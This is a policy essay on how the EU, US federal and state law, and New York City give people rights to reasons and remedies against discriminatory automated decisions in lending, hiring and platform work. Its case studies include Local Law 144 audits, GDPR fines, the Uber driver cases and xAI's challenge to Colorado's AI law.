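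In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which covers lending, but to keep the duty to state principal reasons. Our applicant would still get a letter naming the main factors, but a gap between the approval rates of men and women would no longer count against the bank under that regulation unless it came from unequal treatment. This is an odd combination for opaque models, because the protection it would remove, unlike the one it would keep, doesn't depend on a faithful explanation.

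The order's supporters argue that disparate impact pushes employers to hire by race and sex to keep their ratios high enough. The worry has some basis. In 2004 the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this violated the rights of the candidates who had passed. But federal law already forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can instead look for criteria that predict job performance equally well and exclude fewer women, with little burden on the employer.

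Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so Mobley's case continues without the EEOC. The EEOC's withdrawal mainly hurts people who can't sue for themselves, because the agency could demand an employer's records before anyone had proved discrimination.

State law now provides more of the protection against discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations of October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations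 by the state's attorney general, including that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college.

Colorado went partly the other way when it repealed its 2024 Act, which required a duty of care, impact assessments and risk management programmes. The state's older discrimination law still applies, and companies must keep records for three years, including which version of the system they used. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) advises companies to audit their tools for bias anyway, because the results would help them in court. This is good advice for companies that expect good results, but others may avoid an audit for fear of what it would show.

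### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces their judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

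The auditor computes essentially the same ratio as in the four-fifths example. For a tool that selects people, this is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the share of each group that scored above the median replaces the selection rate. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so an audit would reveal the problem with the 18 Black women. It would not reveal discrimination by age or disability, which the law leaves out. The employer then publishes on its website the rates, the ratios, the number of people in each group and the data source. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

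The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The city relies on embarrassment and other discrimination laws to put pressure on employers with low ratios.

The median is also a poor cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. But if the recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, and 30 come from men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33. The audit should use the employer's actual cut-off.

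The figures an employer publishes also don't always describe that employer. Several employers can share an audit based on their pooled data, so a tool may look fair across 50 companies and still disadvantage women at one of them. An auditor can also use test data if there isn't enough historical data.

A rejected applicant learns nothing from the audit about their own case. But the audit has a major advantage over an explanation because anyone with the same data can redo the calculation and get the same answer.

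### Do assessments become paperwork?

Critics of these duties expect companies to fill in the forms and change nothing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern among American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and over time judges came to treat these as signs of compliance without looking closely at whether they worked. A bank could likewise present its impact assessment as a sign of compliance when someone complains.

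There is some evidence of this with AI. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools that Canadian federal agencies had used or tried. The government had published only 18 algorithmic impact assessments. Many of the tools don't make decisions about people or are too old for the rule, so the true shortfall is smaller than it looks. In New York, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on bias audits and concluded in 2024 that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors often struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

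Amsterdam's experience is more encouraging. The city built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation and chose a readable type. Tests before the launch showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. In a live pilot, it then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also wasn't much good at finding problem applications, and the city dropped it in 2023. The readable design hadn't prevented the bias, which the developers found by counting the wrongly flagged applications in each group.

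The Amsterdam test had consequences because it produced numbers from real cases and the city was willing to stop. Article 27 guarantees neither. It requires a bank to describe risks and safeguards, which a lawyer can do without looking at any decisions. The AI Office still has to write the template for these assessments, and it could ask for refusal rates by sex and age, measured again after six months of use. A bank could still fill in the form carelessly, but an inspector could prove this from the bank's records.

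## Do people use these rights, and are they enforced?

If the bank refuses our applicant's loan and never sends reasons, it breaks the law in both the EU and the United States, but the law is enforced only if someone acts. The applicant can complain to an authority or sue, alone or in a group, and an authority can open its own inquiry. Not every law offers all these routes, and the available figures suggest that few people use the ones they have.

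### Who can act against a company?

Each law in the table has an authority that enforces it and can investigate without a complaint. The laws differ more in whether people can go to court themselves.

| Law | Individual lawsuit | Group lawsuit | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, through a qualified non-profit body | Compensation, and fines up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
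| AI Act | The Act gives no right to compensation | Yes, through a qualified body such as a consumer organisation | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Yes | Losses, plus punitive damages up to $10,000 for one person |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes, for many breaches | Yes | $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful breaches, plus punitive damages |
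| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California ADMT regulations | No | No | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

Under the GDPR, an authority has to look into a complaint and tell the person about its progress within three months. If it doesn't, the person can take the authority to court. Article 85 of the AI Act is weaker. It lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to give the person a decision.

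The European consumer organisation BEUC proposes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who are refused first use their right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, then their right to complain under Article 85 if the answer suggests a breach. This would work well for some breaches. If the explanation shows that nobody oversaw the system, for example, the applicant has something definite to report. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or poor testing, but this is optimistic because a letter about one refusal will rarely show either.

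The AI Act's list of breaches that can be fined up to €15 million includes the deployer's general duties in Article 26 but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. Each member state therefore sets the penalty for a bank that refuses an explanation, and some may set it very low.

Authorities have used the GDPR to fine financial companies for explaining automated decisions poorly. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from someone with a high income and a good credit score. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and said nothing about the customer's case. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing several customers in a similar way.

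An inquiry that an authority opens on its own initiative can reach people who would never complain. In 2022 a courier for the delivery company Glovo died in a road accident in Florence, and the company's system then sent an automatic message closing the courier's account. Italy's data protection authority investigated and in 2024 fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €5 million for how it handled the data of more than 35,000 couriers.

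### How many people use their rights?

In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 41% of Europeans said they had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Actual use may be even lower, since people can easily confuse using this right with making an ordinary complaint to customer service.

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. The research organisation KFF found that private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a programme mainly for older people, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals (about 374,000), and the insurers reversed 81.7% of those (about 306,000). People with insurance bought on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims.

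These figures don't show how many refusals involved AI. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 82% of those who didn't appeal would have won. But if only one in five of the 2.8 million unappealed refusals was wrong, about 565,000 people went without treatment that their insurer should have approved, far more than the number who won on appeal.

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that decisions are good. In a study for the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 Americans check their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and a fifth got a report changed after disputing it. Most of them would probably not have checked their reports without the researchers.

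People use a right when they know about it and using it is easy. Americans sent the CFPB more than 2.5 million complaints about credit reporting in 2024, though credit repair companies were behind some of them. Consumers could see their credit reports, and the complaint form is online.

Requests for information often get poor answers. In a Dutch study published in 2018, René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten had volunteers send more than a hundred requests for their personal data. Many organisations didn't comply with the law, and the volunteers mostly didn't feel that the answers told them what happened to their data. European data protection authorities reached a more favourable result in 2025, after 1,185 organisations answered questions about how they handle such requests. Two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high, but they relied largely on what organisations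 reported about themselves, whereas the Dutch volunteers saw the actual replies.

Complaints to an authority rarely lead to a fine. The privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. Many of the other complaints may have succeeded without a fine, because a company often answers a request once the authority writes to it. Still, a bank that ignores applicants' requests has little reason to expect a fine.

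### What happened in New York?

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to publish bias audits of their hiring tools and notify applicants. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence hiring enough for the law to apply. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one but has decided the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above four fifths, which suggests that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

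The city did little to check whether companies were following the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

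The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. A year of use could cost the employer more than $500,000, far more than an audit. The law failed because hardly anyone was looking for violations, and higher fines alone would not have changed that. Applicants are unlikely to notice that a tool hasn't been audited when they don't know about the tool, so enforcement that depends on complaints will stay idle.

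### What did the Uber and Ola drivers obtain?

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had an advantage over most applicants because they had a union and knew that software managed them. Several, most of them British, asked for their data and the logic behind automated decisions, and sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

Drivers won little against Uber at first. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to hand over some anonymised passenger ratings and, for two drivers accused of fraud, the data behind the accusation. The court accepted Uber's claim that employees in Kraków decided whether to close a driver's account, so it did not treat those decisions as solely automated. Ola did worse because its system deducted money from drivers' earnings without any human involvement. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for those deductions.

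In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in closing several accounts. It ordered Uber to explain those decisions and how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set pay. Ola had to explain the scores it used to estimate the probability of fraud. The court rejected the companies' claims that trade secrets justified withholding all of this information.

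Uber still didn't explain enough, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in two drivers' cases. The drivers obtained important rulings and some data, but they needed three years and a union's lawyers to do it. An order to explain why Uber closed an account also doesn't require Uber to reopen it.

Uber had also argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access, because they wanted the data partly for collective bargaining. The District Court rejected this in 2021. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to let companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than protecting personal data. Some requests are abusive, such as those from people who hope to be paid to drop them. But a driver who wants to know whether the pay is fair has a good reason to ask, and a broad version of this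 rule would block one of the few uses of the right that have worked.

### Why do so few people complain?

Most people who could complain don't know that AI played a part. The 450 applicants the hiring tool screened out get the same email as someone a recruiter rejected after an hour's thought. A notice on the employer's website helps only those who read it and remember it weeks later.

Many of those who do suspect something have little to gain by complaining. Suppose our loan applicant would save €600 with this loan over the next best offer, a complaint takes five hours, and one complaint in twenty succeeds. The complaint is then worth €30 on average, or €6 an hour. Giving up is sensible for the applicant, even if the bank makes the same mistake with 10,000 people, who together lose €6 million.

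The reply may also give them nothing to dispute. In an example from Kerry Thornhill's comment, published by Contestability, an employer tells an applicant only that it considered "employment information".

A discriminatory refusal looks much like any other, so someone who suspects discrimination would have to know how the bank treated other people. None of the individual rights discussed so far provides that information.

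### Would other remedies work better?

The simplest change is for companies to send reasons without waiting for a request. If 2% of the 450 applicants whose applications went unread ask for reasons, the company can give those nine people evasive answers with little risk. If it has to write to all 450, careless letters are more likely to reach someone who recognises a mistake. BEUC wants guidelines on Article 86 to encourage companies to give reasons unprompted, and a short deadline for them to justify any refusal to explain. Guidelines can't add a duty to the article, so the EU would probably have to amend the law to make companies do this.

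The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a platform that suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses to pay for work, to give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. A human must make any decision to close an account, though software may support it. Under this rule, the Uber drivers would have had their reasons at once instead of after three years. Job applicants at ordinary companies would benefit from the same rule.

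Group claims help when each person has little at stake or can't see the pattern alone. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled for Italian trade unions against Deliveroo, whose ranking decided which couriers could book shifts first. Couriers who cancelled late lost points whatever the reason, so those who went on strike dropped in the ranking. The court found this discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000. The unions could prove their case from this one rule without explaining the whole algorithm.

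In the United States, a class action can also make it worthwhile to sue over an automated error. The credit reporting agency TransUnion checked people against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers using only their first and last names. Sergio Ramirez, who had trouble buying a car because of this, sued on behalf of 8,185 people wrongly flagged as possible matches. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business could claim damages for the false alerts, because the other alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. The ruling makes class actions less useful for catching errors before they do damage.

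Authorities are also probably more likely to act on a group's complaint than on one person's. More than 170 French Uber drivers complained together through a human rights organisation, and in January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it needlessly hard to request data.

Researchers can combine many individual requests to find patterns that no one person could recognise alone. In 2018 German campaigners asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them. Journalists analysed about 2,800 and found people with poor ratings but no negative entries. However, the volunteers weren't typical of the population, and the records didn't reveal the formula. An auditor with a right to the company's own data would avoid both problems, and New York's experience suggests that the auditor should be someone other than the department in charge. The Platform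 Work Directive partly provides for this by letting workers' representatives bring in an expert to examine the system. Larger platforms have to pay for the expert.

One person's lawsuit can sometimes change things for everyone, as OQ's and CK's did when they went to court over their credit scores. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria that people can check for themselves, a much better result than OQ could have expected from a letter of explanation. But the EU can't rely on individuals to spend years in court over a loan or a €10 phone contract.

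### Colorado's only enforcer

In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the new disclosure and review rights. The statute creates no new right to sue, though people keep their existing claims, including those for discrimination. Under the statute, using the technology is no defence to such a claim.

Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to cure a violation, but a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that chance. Crenshaw asked for rules saying that "knowing" and "repeated" mean systemic or uncorrected violations, not isolated errors. That is reasonable for "repeated", since a bank that makes one mistake in a template will repeat it in every letter, but less reasonable for "knowing", because someone who deliberately withholds reasons from even one applicant doesn't need a second chance.

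The statute doesn't define a cure. If a bank sends 3,000 refusal letters that don't mention its scoring model, it could claim a cure by correcting the template within 60 days, without writing again to the people it refused. The Attorney General should accept a cure only if the bank also writes to them again, since otherwise banks have a reason to wait for the notice before complying.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week. The law covers lending, hiring, housing, insurance, education and public benefits. The department can use other staff too, but it probably won't inspect any given company.

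The Colorado General Assembly required the Attorney General to report every January from 2028 on how many lawsuits the office filed and how many companies used the chance to fix violations. The report doesn't have to include how many people complained or asked for a review, so legislators may not know how many complaints there were for each lawsuit. The reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030, so legislators will get only two reports unless they extend it.

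### The xAI lawsuit

For now, the Attorney General can't enforce the law. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop Colorado's 2024 Act. xAI made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, arguing that the Act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Joining the suit was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

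Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of its AI Act because the legislature was about to rewrite it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the Attorney General from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, including the current statute. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the Act against xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to xAI and seems to protect every company.

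If the judge rules on 1 April 2027, the order will bar the Attorney General from ever acting on violations that occurred up to 15 April. Someone rejected that February without being told about the software would have rights that the state's only enforcer couldn't protect. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to request the injunction, so its deadline would be 17 December if the rules became final on 19 November.

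xAI's case looks much weaker against the new statute. The legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of both xAI and the Justice Department, and it didn't keep the exception for diversity. What remains is mostly a duty to tell people facts about decisions, and American courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opens by praising AI as an instrument for discovering knowledge and expressing ideas, which describes a chatbot better than a credit score.

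It isn't clear that Colorado's law affects xAI. A developer owes documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed its product for important decisions about people, and xAI could avoid that duty by forbidding customers to use Grok for them. Rulings against xAI in Minnesota don't help predict the outcome of this case because they concern a very different law, a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. A court has twice refused xAI's request to block that ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

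The lawsuit may already have had some effect, though less than it seems. LexBlog notes that Governor Polis asked for changes when he signed the Act in 2024, and attributes most of the rewrite to business pressure. The federal government and xAI mainly pushed the legislature to act sooner.

### Could Congress override the state laws?

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the Justice Department's intervention to a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it.

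Congress can override a state's statute, though an executive order can't. In June, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

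The effect of such a bill depends on which laws it covers. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the House draft as overriding laws on AI development. An employer that uses AI to rank applicants isn't developing it, so Colorado's letters and reviews might survive. The bill might still override Colorado's rules for developers. A bank could then have a duty to describe a model even though the company that built it had no duty to help.

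A good argument for a single federal standard is that a company hiring in 30 states would rather write one letter than 30. But a bill that removed the state rules without replacing them would leave rejected job applicants with almost no right to reasons, because federal law gives them so little. Democrats are set to control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

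### Would lighter rules serve people better?

Business groups say detailed rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect, because a small employer that spends time tracing data brokers has less time to review applications. Crenshaw, for example, asks that companies get 45 days, rather than the October draft's 15, to list every third party that holds relevant data about a person. If Colorado can't postpone everything, the Chamber would accept staged dates that put the most important duties first, including human review.

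That idea has merit, even though it comes from a lobby. A refused tenant gains more from a reviewer who reads the file next month than from a perfect list of databases, and an office with two days a week for the work can check one duty more easily than ten. The Chamber is also right to distrust the promise of lenient enforcement, because Attorney General Phil Weiser's last term ends in January 2027 and his successor can drop it.

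But New York's law was light too, and few of the employers the students checked had published anything. A company that expects no inspection or lawsuit has little reason to comply, even when the rules are easy to follow. It would be fair for Colorado to simplify its rules if it let people sue a company that ignores their request for reasons, perhaps for a fixed $500. Most companies would answer to avoid paying, and the Attorney General could concentrate on the tools that nobody outside the company can see.
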